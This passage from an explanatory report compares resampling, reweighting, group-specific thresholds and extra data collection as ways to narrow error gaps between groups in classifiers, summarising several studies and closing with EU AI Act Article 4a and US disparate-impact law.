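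gap in error ≈ |variance in group A − variance in group B|

Anything that makes the network worse can still narrow the gap, because a model that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds. A developer who looks only at the gap and the overall accuracy would mistake this for an ordinary trade-off. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-served group, and collecting more data from that group if that accuracy is too low.

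Since variance falls when the training data becomes more varied, they also tried adding new images. Their method, g-SMOTE, uses an image generator to blend several similar photographs into a new one. With 10,000 training images, it raised average accuracy from 89.41% to 89.58%, and accuracy for the worse-served sex from 85.68% to 85.91%. The gap in sensitivity grew from 23.2 points to 24.7, so a developer judging by the gap alone would have rejected the method even though both accuracies improved slightly.

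When they treated the four combinations of sex and label as the groups and gave most of the new images to the worst group, the trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy returned. With 160,000 training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the sensitivity gap fell from 22.0 points to 12.3, but average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Balancing can therefore look like an improvement or like levelling down, depending on how the groups are defined. Suppose a network is right about 99% of the men in the CelebA test set who are not blond and 36% of the blond men. Its accuracy for men is 97.5%. If balancing changes those figures to 91% and 83%, accuracy for blond men, the worst group, rises by 47 points, but accuracy for all men falls to 90.8% because fewer than 3% of them are blond. The methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested are still open to criticism, since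 all but one of them also lowered sensitivity.

### Newer tests on text

Researchers have worked on the older benchmarks for years, so results on other data are a useful check. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, trained text classifiers on data from two sources, such as clinical notes from two places. In the training data, positive examples were about four times as common in one source as in the other. The test data reversed this pattern, as might happen if a hospital changed which patients it screened. The tasks were finding mentions of drug abuse, predicting death from hospital notes and detecting hate speech.

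The table shows worst-cell accuracy for ordinary training, the two simple kinds of balancing, group DRO and LISA. LISA blends pairs of training examples and was the best of the fifteen more complex methods.

| | Drug abuse | Death | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Oversampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Undersampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
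| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| LISA | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |

Simple balancing again did at least as well as the alternatives, and it also helped when the researchers replaced source with sex or race. Group DRO, which did best on the older benchmarks, did no better than ordinary training. Undersampling and oversampling performed almost equally well, perhaps because the imbalance was mild. Undersampling to balance the four cells exactly would keep about 40% of the rows, compared with 3.4% in CelebA.

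Early stopping did not fix ordinary training here. Even if the researchers had chosen the stopping point using the test data, worst-cell accuracy would have stayed well below its level on data that resembled the training set. Some models were also still unusable after balancing. When predicting death, both balanced models misclassified more than half of the examples in their worst cell.

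## How does resampling compare with other ways of narrowing the gap?

Resampling changes the data before training. A developer can also constrain the model during training, adjust its decisions afterwards, or collect data from more people in the group the model serves badly.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling or fixed weights | Group labels in the training data | One ordinary training run | The make-up of the data, and error rates only indirectly |
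| Learned weights | Group labels in the training or validation data | Extra computation, sometimes thousands of training runs | A chosen balance of accuracy and fairness |
| Constraint during training | Group labels in the training data and a compatible algorithm | Often many training runs | The gap at the model's own threshold |
| Group thresholds | Each person's group when the decision is made | Almost nothing | Selection rates or error rates directly |
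| More data | New people and their true outcomes | Fieldwork and labelling | How much the model can learn about the group |

### Setting a threshold for each group

In the first hospital's test, the model caught 80% of returning patients in group A and 50% in group B. Staff could close that gap without changing the model by lowering group B's threshold until the model flagged 80% of group B's returning patients in records held out of training.

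Equalized odds is harder to achieve because one threshold sets both error rates. At a sensitivity of 80%, the model's specificity might be 90% in group A but only 70% in group B. The hospital could match the two groups only by making the model worse for group A, for example by replacing some of its decisions with random ones. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing a gap of five percentage points removed the need for random decisions.

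### Four programmes with limited places

Many public programmes can help only a fixed number of people, so a model used in one has to rank the candidates. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, compared fairness methods on four such problems. Three came from their work with government agencies, and the fourth uses public data from DonorsChoose, a charity that raises money for classroom projects.

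| Outcome to predict | Cases | Places | Base rate | Groups defined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to jail, Kansas | 61,192 | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing violation, San Jose | 4,593 | 500 | 43% | Median income |
| Leaving school, El Salvador | 801,242 | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to grade |
| Classroom project left unfunded | 210,310 | 1,000 | 24% | Poverty level |

They trained many models on earlier records and tested them on later ones, as an agency would have to. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that really had the outcome, and fairness by the ratio of the two groups' sensitivities. When they chose models for precision alone, the disparities ranged from 30% to 100%, where 100% means one group's sensitivity is twice the other's.

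They tried six resampling methods, running each once by repeating rows and once by dropping them. One method equalised only the group sizes. Four equalised the base rates, either at 50% or at the advantaged group's rate, with or without equal group sizes. One of these four is the cell-balanced sample. The sixth raised only the disadvantaged group's base rate, to 50%.

The results were inconsistent. In the crowdfunding data, the four recipes that equalised base rates narrowed the gap, and many recipes also helped in the school data. None produced a fair model in the housing or jail data. The recipe that changed only one group's base rate was the least predictable. On the crowdfunding data, it produced a model that selected nobody from the disadvantaged group, which is surprising because a higher base rate should raise a group's scores. Repeating rows gave similar results to dropping them.

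Removing the group column narrowed the gap in the same two problems where resampling did. Lamba and colleagues suggest that both methods work by keeping the model from using group membership. If so, the disparities in the housing and jail data probably came from other columns. Removing race from the jail data made the models slightly less fair.

Setting a separate score threshold for each group improved fairness in all four problems and removed the disparity in most of them, with a negligible loss of precision. Because scores drift over time, the researchers used one period to decide how many places each group should get, then applied those numbers to the next. Adding thresholds to resampling closed the gaps that resampling had left, but was no more precise than using thresholds alone. Training a separate model for each group was also fair, apparently because of the thresholds used to combine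 the models.

A fairness constraint applied during training barely reduced the disparity in three of the four problems and made it worse in the fourth. It equalised missed cases at the model's decision boundary, but a programme with few places uses a much stricter cutoff, where the constraint does not apply.

### Why a fixed number of places changes the trade-off

Suppose a programme uses an accurate model to fill 100 places. The model selects 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and 55% of the people selected from each group will have the outcome. In total, 200 people in group A and 40 in group B will have the outcome, so sensitivity is 25% in group A and 14% in group B.

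The last people selected from group A have a risk of 52%, and the next in line from group B have a risk of 50%. If the programme gives seven of group A's places to group B, sensitivity becomes about 23% in both groups and precision falls from 55.0% to 54.9%.

Each swap reduces the number of correct predictions by 0.04 on average, because the programme finds 0.02 fewer true cases and raises 0.02 more false alarms. In the thousand-person hospital, the reduction was 0.2 for each changed decision and depended on how far a patient's risk was from 50%. With fixed places, it depends only on the difference between two people's risks, which is small if both are near the cutoff. Seven people in group A still lose their places, and the reduction in correct predictions is larger if the next person in line has a much lower risk.

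When the number of places is fixed, the inflated scores from cell-balancing are also harmless, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the ranking. Models trained on a cell-balanced sample and an independence sample would select the same people if they learned the exact odds.

### A benchmark of 11,000 models

Researchers have published hundreds of methods meant to improve on group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt identified two flaws in how these methods were compared with thresholds. The comparisons usually required thresholds to reach exact equality but let the other methods leave a gap, which reduces accuracy less. The methods also started from different models, so one could look better only because its starting model was better.

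To correct the second flaw, they set each model's group thresholds to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They call this "unprocessing" and use it to show how good the model's underlying scores are. They trained 1,000 models on each of five tasks from US census surveys, using twenty combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with fifty random settings each. The datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows and four racial groups. For each task, they picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and set its group thresholds for a range of permitted gaps.

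That single model matched or beat all 1,000 others at every size of gap. In three of the five tasks it had been trained with a fairness method, but its advantage came from better scores, since the other models were no more accurate when fairness was ignored. Further tests with two racial groups and on a survey of medical spending gave the same result. One of the constraint methods took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

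This result is expected in theory, because if a model's scores are close to the best possible, thresholds set on them are close to the best way to equalise error rates. The benchmark included two methods that alter the data before training, but not plain resampling. Since thresholds can reproduce resampling's shift in the scores, resampling is unlikely to do better than thresholds on this kind of data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

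Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, tested 18 variants of 13 methods on three datasets and reached a more qualified conclusion. Methods that adjust predictions after training were generally the fastest, coped best with errors in the training data and worked similarly with every learning algorithm. But they gave developers less room to balance accuracy against fairness, a limitation that Cruz and Hardt's adjustable tolerance partly addresses. Methods that change the data gave noticeably different results with different algorithms, and often missed their fairness target when the data contained errors.

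### Tuning the amount of resampling

Lamba and colleagues resampled by fixed rules, but a developer can also search for the right amount of resampling. González-Zelaya, Salas and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising fairness through parametrised data sampling*, control the resampling with one number, *d*. Each group keeps its own base rate when *d* is 1, the base rates are equal when it is 0, and the groups have swapped base rates when it is −1. Their method, ParDS, searches for the value of *d* that gives the smallest gap.

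The table shows results for a logistic regression on census income data, with the search aimed at demographic parity. The selection ratio is the rate of positive predictions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group, so 1 means parity.

| | No resampling | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE | Preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best *d* | | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.82 | 0.18 |
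| Selection ratio | 0.30 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 83.2% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Sensitivity | 59% | 43% | 43% | 49% | 48% |

Accuracy fell by less than two points, but the models found far fewer of the high earners. Undersampling also took 35% less time than training on all the data, including the time to draw the sample, while SMOTE took more than eight times as long.

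Equalising base rates in the training data did not achieve demographic parity for the three methods that choose rows without regard to the decision boundary. If 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, a *d* of −0.61 means training on data in which about 15% of men and 27% of women are high earners. Equal base rates in training can at best equalise the error rates. Even then, the group with the higher actual base rate gets more positive predictions, so demographic parity requires a further shift. Preferential sampling needed less correction because it copies and removes borderline cases, which moves the boundary more.

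The method fails when the outcomes are easy to tell apart. González-Zelaya and colleagues made artificial datasets with a single feature and increased the distance between positives and negatives. As the distance grew, *d* had less and less effect on the gap, because fewer people were near the threshold and a shift in the scores changed fewer decisions. Assigning some of the labels at random made the method effective again.

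Correcting for one characteristic can also fail to help groups defined by others. When the researchers corrected the census data for gender alone, the shares of positive predictions for people under 35, non-white people and people born abroad stayed level or fell. Defining the disadvantaged group by all four characteristics together raised the shares for all of them.

### Which rows to add

The best way to choose rows depends on the fairness measure. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid combined three target sizes with three ways of choosing rows and tested all nine combinations on ten datasets with five learning algorithms. They used Fair-SMOTE's generator to make artificial rows from the chosen ones, so the study does not test simply repeating existing rows.

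Preferential selection with the independence target ranked first on demographic parity but seventh of ten on equalized odds. Uniform selection with the same target ranked first on equalized odds and fifth on demographic parity. The untreated models ranked first on accuracy and last on both fairness measures. Adding only rows with positive labels from the disadvantaged group was a compromise, ranking between second and fourth on both fairness measures.

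Preferential selection can overshoot, as it did for race in the census data. The error gap is the average difference in sensitivity and false-positive rate, and a negative gap means the disadvantaged group had the lower rates.

| | Selection ratio | Error gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.41 | −9 points | 82% |
| Independence target, uniform | 0.73 | +1 point | 82% |
| Independence target, preferential | 1.21 | +12 points | 82% |
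| Equal cells, uniform | 0.79 | 0 points | 77% |

With preferential selection, the disadvantaged group received positive predictions 21% more often than the other group, and the error gap reversed. This is consistent with ParDS, where preferential sampling needed a small *d*. Making the cells equal removed the error gap but lowered accuracy by five points, partly because it inflates every score when positives are scarce.

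### Weights found by a search

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* replaces Kamiran and Calders's formula with a genetic algorithm. The search starts with twenty random sets of cell weights, favours those that give the best accuracy and fairness, and combines and alters them over fifty generations. Testing each set requires training the model ten times, on different parts of the data.

The researchers used random forests on eleven datasets and scored each method by the range of trade-offs it offered. With accuracy and demographic parity as the criteria, evolved weights beat both equal weights and Kamiran and Calders's weights on ten datasets. When differences in missed cases replaced demographic parity, evolved weights beat both on only two. Kamiran and Calders's weights were not significantly better than equal weights with either fairness measure.

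The comparison favours the search, which tried 1,000 different sets of weights. The other methods reran a single set with 1,000 random seeds, so they had much less chance to produce a wide range of trade-offs. The use of random forests may also explain why the fixed weights performed poorly, since Liu's calibration results suggest that forests respond little to weighting.

A toy example in the paper shows why demographic parity is easier to improve. A model predicts a positive outcome for none of the two people in one group and three of the four in another. After reweighting, it predicts a positive outcome for one person in the second group and still none in the first. The gap falls from 75 percentage points to 25 without benefiting anyone in the first group, and four of the six predictions are correct both times.

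Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, give each row its own weight. They use an influence function to estimate how removing a row would change each group's total loss, which avoids retraining the model for every row. A row can lose some or all of its weight if removing it would help the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one. A limit on the estimated loss of accuracy restricts how far the weights can fall.

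For a small neural network, the paper compares IFFair to weighting each example in inverse proportion to the size of its cell, which is the weighted version of a cell-balanced sample. The gap is the average of the differences in sensitivity and false-positive rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy: no weights | Cell weights | IFFair | Gap: no weights | Cell weights | IFFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
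| Bank marketing | 96.9% | 92.7% | 96.8% | 12.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| German credit | 76.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 19.6 | 42.8 | 5.2 |
| Law school | 90.6% | 77.1% | 90.7% | 16.0 | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| Census income | 84.2% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 20.2 | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 62.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 28.2 | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| Violent crime | 81.0% | 74.4% | 79.5% | 36.9 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| Medical care use | 85.2% | 78.5% | 85.2% | 20.3 | 9.8 | 6.7 |

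Cell weights lowered accuracy by about five points on average, and IFFair barely changed it. Cell weights left the smaller gap on three datasets and IFFair on four. Every model used a threshold of 0.5, so part of the accuracy lost with cell weights probably came from inflated scores, which a developer could correct. Cell weights doubled the gap on German credit, but that dataset has only 1,000 rows.

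With logistic regression, IFFair appeared to raise accuracy on some datasets, such as from 71.0% to 77.8% on the law school data. But the neural network was 90.6% accurate on that data without any sample weights, so the logistic regression was a weak starting point, which is the second flaw that Cruz and Hardt described.

### Collecting more data

New records from the badly served group add information that repeated rows cannot. If the hospital added 450 group B patients with the same base rate to its 1,000 training rows, the effective size of its cell-balanced sample would rise from 178 to about 1,070, a sixfold gain from 45% more rows.

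Pang, Wang and colleagues, in *Fairness Without Harm*, choose which new records to label. They need group labels only for a small validation set. For each unlabelled candidate, their method estimates whether training on it would improve accuracy and fairness on that set. It then obtains the true labels of the most promising candidates and keeps those that still seem to improve both.

Researchers tested the method on face photographs, census records and reoffending data. On the photographs, it produced smaller gaps than random selection and other ways of choosing new data, at similar accuracy. On the census data, it had the smallest gap in sensitivity, but its demographic parity gap was similar to those of the other methods. The method also depends on the quality of the validation set. When the researchers cut that set to about 400 photographs, a fifth of its size, the demographic parity gap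 in detecting smiles grew from 8.4 points to 11.7. The candidates came from the same datasets as the training data, so the experiments did not test the hardest part of the work, finding people whom the original data missed.

Collecting more data can be impractical when the outcome is rare. Researchers would need about two million more records to double the number of suicide records among Asian patients in the Californian data. Like equalising the group sizes, collecting more data does not change base rates or recording errors, so it will not remove a gap that comes from either.

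### Thresholds or resampling?

If staff know each person's group and are allowed to use it, the case for group-specific thresholds is stronger than for resampling. The developer can choose which error rate to equalise, check it on real data and adjust the thresholds later without retraining. The main technical requirement is enough held-out positive cases in every group, because a threshold based on ten cases would be unreliable.

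Resampling needs group labels only for training, provided the model does not take group as an input. This helps when staff do not know a person's group or cannot use it, but leaving group out of the model makes the size of the shift hard to predict. The Californian models took race as an input, so they needed it at prediction time, as thresholds would.

Resampling can also be used with any learning algorithm, because a developer can always train on the new rows, but Islam and colleagues found that its effect differs greatly between algorithms. Its clearest advantage is that it can change what a model learns, as it did for the networks that recognised blond hair partly by gender. Adjusting thresholds cannot do that, because it leaves the ranking within each group unchanged.

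### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the type of data. On large tables of census records, boosted trees probably extract most of the available information, so the main remaining choice is where to set the cutoffs. On images and text, models can miss information in ordinary training that they learn in balanced training.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure used. Defrance and colleagues found that methods applied before training improved the one fairness measure they targeted more efficiently, while methods applied during training improved several at once. Cruz and Hardt's threshold tool did much worse when the benchmark was based on scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Studies that report only overall accuracy can miss losses that, as Ionescu and colleagues showed, fall mostly on small groups with higher base rates.

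González-Zelaya and colleagues list a selection ratio of 0.85 and an accuracy of 81% for a threshold method, compared with 0.98 and 82% for ParDS with the same type of classifier. But the threshold method was designed to equalise error rates, not selection rates, and its figures come from another paper.

Studies disagree most sharply over whether resampling is reliable, and differences in tuning may explain why. Lamba and colleagues applied the same six recipes everywhere, while González-Zelaya and colleagues searched for the best amount of resampling, *d*, for each algorithm. On one dataset, the best *d* was 0.83 for AdaBoost, which combines many simple models, but −1.15, more than a full swap of the groups' base rates, for naive Bayes. An amount that suits one algorithm can therefore leave a large gap in another, or reverse the gap.

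## When is resampling worth using in practice?

Before deciding how much to resample, a developer should find out what causes the gap in error between groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Each has its own remedy, and resampling mainly affects bias.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose we train the same kind of model a hundred times, each time on a new sample of patients, and use each model to predict whether one woman will return to the hospital. Her true risk is 80%, so the best possible prediction is that she will return, and it is wrong 20% of the time. This error is called noise, and no model using the same columns can avoid it.

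Suppose that 70 of the models predict a return and 30 do not. A model picked at random is wrong 38% of the time (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80%), compared with 20% for the best prediction. The extra error comes from variance, meaning that the prediction depends on which sample the model was trained on. If most of the models predicted that she would not return, the typical prediction would differ from the best one, and the error would come from bias.

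Chen and colleagues proved that the gap between two groups splits in the same way:

gap = |(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|

| Part | Usual cause of a difference | What reduces it | What resampling does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The columns explain the outcome better in one group | New columns | Cannot reduce it, but can offset it with bias |
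| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model | Moves error from one group to the other |
| Variance | One group has too few distinct people | More people | Repeating rows does not reduce it, and dropping rows can increase it |

In the thousand-person hospital, the model used every patient's exact risk, so it had no bias or variance, and the whole difference in sensitivity, 70% against 37%, came from noise. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, a developer can close the gap only by adding information or by accepting more bias or variance. Balancing took the second route by making the model flag sixty patients whom the most accurate rule would not have flagged.

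Resampling is easier to justify when the gap comes from statistical bias. In the college example, training on balanced data replaced a rule that suited the larger group with one that suited the smaller group. But a more flexible model could have suited both, so the developer should try that first.

### Finding out which part dominates

To see how much of a gap comes from variance, a developer can train on random subsets of increasing size and measure each group's error at every size. Chen and colleagues found that these errors fit a simple curve, where *n* is the number of training rows:

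error = α × *n*^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the data grows. The floor, δ, is the noise plus any bias that more data will not remove. If the gap is still closing when the full dataset is used, collecting data from more people should narrow it further.

They tested this on census income data with a random forest that was not given gender. It missed 39% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women. Increasing the training data from 1,000 rows to 10,000 cut the gap in missed cases between men and women by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data this gap would settle at about 4 percentage points. The gap in false alarms was already about 8 points, where they estimated it would settle, so more rows of the same kind would not have narrowed it.

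Part of the remaining gap seemed to come from the columns in the data. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other jobs, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available columns explain managers' pay better for men, and that finer job categories could help. A developer who looked only at the overall gap would not have found this, and resampling cannot add the missing information.

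The study tested only the effect of more data, so its results do not show how resampling would have performed. Noise is also hard to measure directly. On the census data, the study's nearest-neighbour method only narrowed it to between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women.

### What causes what

A gap can also arise because the model relies on a link between group and outcome that will not hold for the people it later serves. Balancing is meant to remove that link. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) worked out when it succeeds. They used what this report calls the independence sample and tested four artificial cases on data without the link.

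| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured strip | Colour linked to digit | 72% | 38% |
| Digits with a coloured strip | Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Reviews with altered words | Only the outcomes balanced | 56% | 9% |
| Reviews with altered words | Balanced | 58% | 40% |
| Digits with a strip and a cross | Balanced on the strip | 65% | 56% |
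| Digits whose colour also depends on the digit | Balanced | 67% | 0% |

In the first case, a network classified handwritten digits as small or large. Each image had a strip of red or blue noise, and one of the two labels was correct for 95% of the red images but only 10% of the blue ones. Balancing almost completely removed the colour shortcut. It worked because the digit determines the strokes and the colour doesn't affect them.

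The second task was to predict whether people found a product review helpful, so the cause runs the other way, from the text to the outcome. Schrouff and colleagues added a meaningless ending to common words as the group marker. Balancing made the model fairer but much less accurate. Its accuracy was 57% on its own training mix, against 66% for the model trained with only the outcomes balanced. A penalty that kept predictions independent of the marker worked better on the original data than on the balanced data. In the original data, the useful parts of the text were unrelated to the marker. Selecting rows by outcome made them related, so the penalty removed useful information along with the marker.

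The last two cases failed for different reasons. In one, a green cross in the corner was also linked to the answer, and balancing on the coloured strip did not remove that link. In the other, the colour depended on both the digit and the group, so the network could not separate them.

Schrouff and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee that balancing works against a link of this kind. First, among people with the same outcome, the useful features must not depend on group. Second, once the group is known, the remaining features must carry no information about the outcome or the useful features. The guarantee covers only the best possible model on the balanced data, and balancing sometimes works when these conditions don't hold.

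Diagnosing a disease from an X-ray can come close to meeting these conditions if the disease causes the shadow on the image and looks the same in every group. Predicting who will return to hospital probably does not, because some of the inputs, such as living alone, are causes of the outcome, and several inputs may be linked to group membership.

### Group labels and small cells

Resampling gives a small group a large weight, so even a few errors in the group column can have a large effect. Suppose staff record 2% of the hospital's 950 group A patients as belonging to group B, and 10% of its 50 group B patients as belonging to group A. The recorded group B then has 64 members, 19 of whom belong to group A. In a cell-balanced sample, these 19 people would get much of the weight that the developer intended for group B.

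The number of distinct people in the smallest cell also limits resampling, and that number falls quickly as a developer combines attributes. Schrouff and colleagues note that matching cell sizes is feasible only when group and outcome take few values. Five attributes with two values each make 32 groups, or 64 cells with a yes-or-no outcome. The hospital's 1,000 rows would leave an average of about 16 patients in each cell.

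Real cells are much less even than that. Suppose each attribute has a 10% minority, the attributes are independent, and 20% of every group returns. Among a million patients, only ten would belong to all five minorities, and two of those would return. In a cell-balanced sample of a million rows, each of those two patients would appear about 7,800 times.

No fixed minimum group size suits every problem. The Californian researchers left out a group with 264 suicide records but kept one with 1,246. A developer with many attributes can balance the data on one or two and then check the others in testing. This check is necessary because González-Zelaya and colleagues found that correcting for gender alone did not help groups defined by age, race or birthplace.

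The test data needs enough people too. The margin of error for a measured sensitivity *s*, based on *n* positive cases, is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

The first hospital's model caught 10 of group B's 20 returning patients, a sensitivity of 50%. The margin of error is 22 points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. The 30-point gap between the groups could be as small as 7 points or as large as 53. With 400 returning patients from group B, the margin of error for the group's sensitivity would be 5 points.

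### How to judge the result

The developer should compare the resampled and original models on test records that keep the population's real proportions. The developer should set each model's threshold on separate validation records, also in real proportions, so that both models flag the same number of people. Otherwise a model can appear better at finding cases only because it flags more patients, as the Californian random forest did. If staff will read the scores as probabilities, the developer also has to check calibration in every group, because balancing inflates scores.

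The comparison should show each group's sensitivity and specificity before and after resampling, as well as the gap between groups, because choosing by the gap alone can favor a much worse network. Schrouff and colleagues give an extreme example from the celebrity photographs. When they trained a network on the original images with a penalty for violating equalized odds, the violation fell from 0.24 to 0.001, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 31% to 15%. A network trained on balanced images still had a violation of 0.13 but got 67% right in the worst group.

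Chance in the test data affects fairness gaps far more than it affects accuracy. Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty measured this in *Robustness of Fairness* by using the bootstrap as Efron intended, to estimate sampling variability. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS reoffending data, with race as an input, then tested it on 800 bootstrap samples drawn from the 1,150 held-out defendants.

| Data and sensitive input | Accuracy | Typical variation | Gap in sensitivity | Typical variation |
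|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 62.7% | 1.4 points | 38.5 points | 4.5 points |
| South German credit, age | 77.3% | 2.0 points | 14.9 points | 6.6 points |

(The variation is the standard deviation, calculated from the published variances.) On the credit data, a single test set could easily have shown a gap of 8 points or of 22 for the same model. If a developer resampled and saw the gap fall from 22 points to 8, the resampling might therefore have had no effect. The developer can check by testing the models trained with and without resampling on the same bootstrap samples and looking at how the difference between them varies.

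### When the predictions themselves are unstable

Kamp and colleagues held the model fixed and varied the test data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), varied the training data. They drew 101 bootstrap samples from each training set, trained a model on each, and repeated this for ten splits of the data. For every person in the test set, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of these models agree:

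self-consistency = 1 − (2 × number predicting yes × number predicting no) ÷ (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models. If 90 of 100 models predict yes for a person, self-consistency is 0.82. If the models split evenly, it is about 0.5, and the person's prediction depends on which model the developer happened to keep.

For random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Yet averaged over all the models, the error rates for white and non-white defendants differed by only one percentage point. Cooper and colleagues found small average differences on almost every benchmark they tried, before applying any fairness method. They conclude that many published gaps came from studying a handful of unstable models, and that many fairness methods were correcting gaps that were not reliably there.

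The instability is a serious finding, but the claim that most benchmarks are nearly fair depends on how the study measures error. In the published tables, false alarms and missed cases add up to each group's overall error rate, so they must be shares of everyone in the group. Sensitivity is measured only among people with the outcome. On the census data, one of the two exceptions, the models look worse for men by the study's measure because the high earners they missed were 5.3% of all women and 11.6% of all men. But only about 11% of the women and 31% of the men were high earners, so the models missed about 47% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men.

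This may also explain why Kamp and colleagues found a 22-point gap in sensitivity on COMPAS even without race as an input. They used a different model and compared only Black and white defendants, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But averaging over models does not by itself eliminate a gap in sensitivity.

Cooper and colleagues also propose a remedy in which many models vote on each person. If the models disagree too much, the system makes no prediction and leaves the case to someone else. On the census data, this narrowed the gap in missed cases from 6.3 points to 4.1, by their measure, but the system made no prediction for 28% of men and 11% of women. When each voter was itself a group of models, those shares fell to 5% and 2%, and the gap was 5.8 points.

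Resampling adds another source of randomness, because the developer trains on one random draw. Reeves and colleagues redrew their data and retrained ten times for this reason. A developer could also keep all the models, each trained on its own balanced draw, and combine their predictions by vote. Together, the models would use many of the rows from the larger groups that a single draw leaves out.

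### From experiments to working systems

Whether a company can use resampling depends partly on how much group data it has. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), most of them at LinkedIn, rank methods by how much of this data they need. Some methods need none, and some need it only for validation. Resampling also needs it for training, and group thresholds need it for each decision. A company may only be able to get a small validation set from volunteers, which is enough to choose between models but not to resample.

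Hsu and colleagues also compare the engineering work. Adjusting a finished model's outputs is usually easiest, since engineers can attach the adjustment to any model, test it against the unadjusted version and remove it. Changing the data usually requires a detailed understanding of every feature, which is difficult for a central team that looks after many models. Resampling by cell is simpler than most such changes because it uses only the group and outcome columns, but every change to the proportions requires retraining the model.

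Hsu and colleagues tested methods on benchmarks, not in a live product. Reeves and colleagues used past hospital records. Lamba and colleagues' fairness analysis also used past records, although three of their four problems came from government agencies. Such studies can show whom a resampled model would have flagged, but not whether staff would have acted on the flags or whether the people who got a call were better off. The US Department of Veterans Affairs changed the inputs to a live model, but not the make-up of its training data.

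### European law: using sensitive data to correct bias

Developers need to know who belongs to each group to balance the groups, and European law restricts the use of that information. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the rules in July 2026 by amending the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A new Article 4a replaced Article 10(5), which had covered only providers of high-risk systems.

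Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, these providers may "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data, to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The special categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so ordinary data protection rules apply to those. A provider must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
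- Technical limits prevent reuse, and security is state of the art.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require them to look for such bias.

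The European Commission had proposed a looser test, under which the use of sensitive data would only have to be necessary. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that it remain strictly necessary, as National Law Review reported, and lawmakers restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but it did not postpone the permission to use sensitive data.

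Article 4a neither recommends resampling nor rules it out, because it doesn't specify a method of correction. Its deletion rule probably suits resampling better than group thresholds. With resampling, a developer can balance the data, train the model, check it and then delete the group column. Thresholds need each person's group for as long as the model is in use, which makes it harder to argue that the correction is ever finished. After deletion, though, the developer would need to collect group data again to check whether the gap had come back. Meeting all six conditions allows the developer to process the data, but doesn't establish that the finished model treats people lawfully.

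### American law: race in training and race in decisions

Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice with unequal effects can be unlawful even if nobody intended them. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a neutral-looking system that harms a protected group is unlawful unless it serves an important interest and no less discriminatory design exists. The report argues that this encourages developers to test for unequal results and adjust their training data. If a resampled model narrowed a gap with little loss of accuracy, a plaintiff could point to it as the less discriminatory design.

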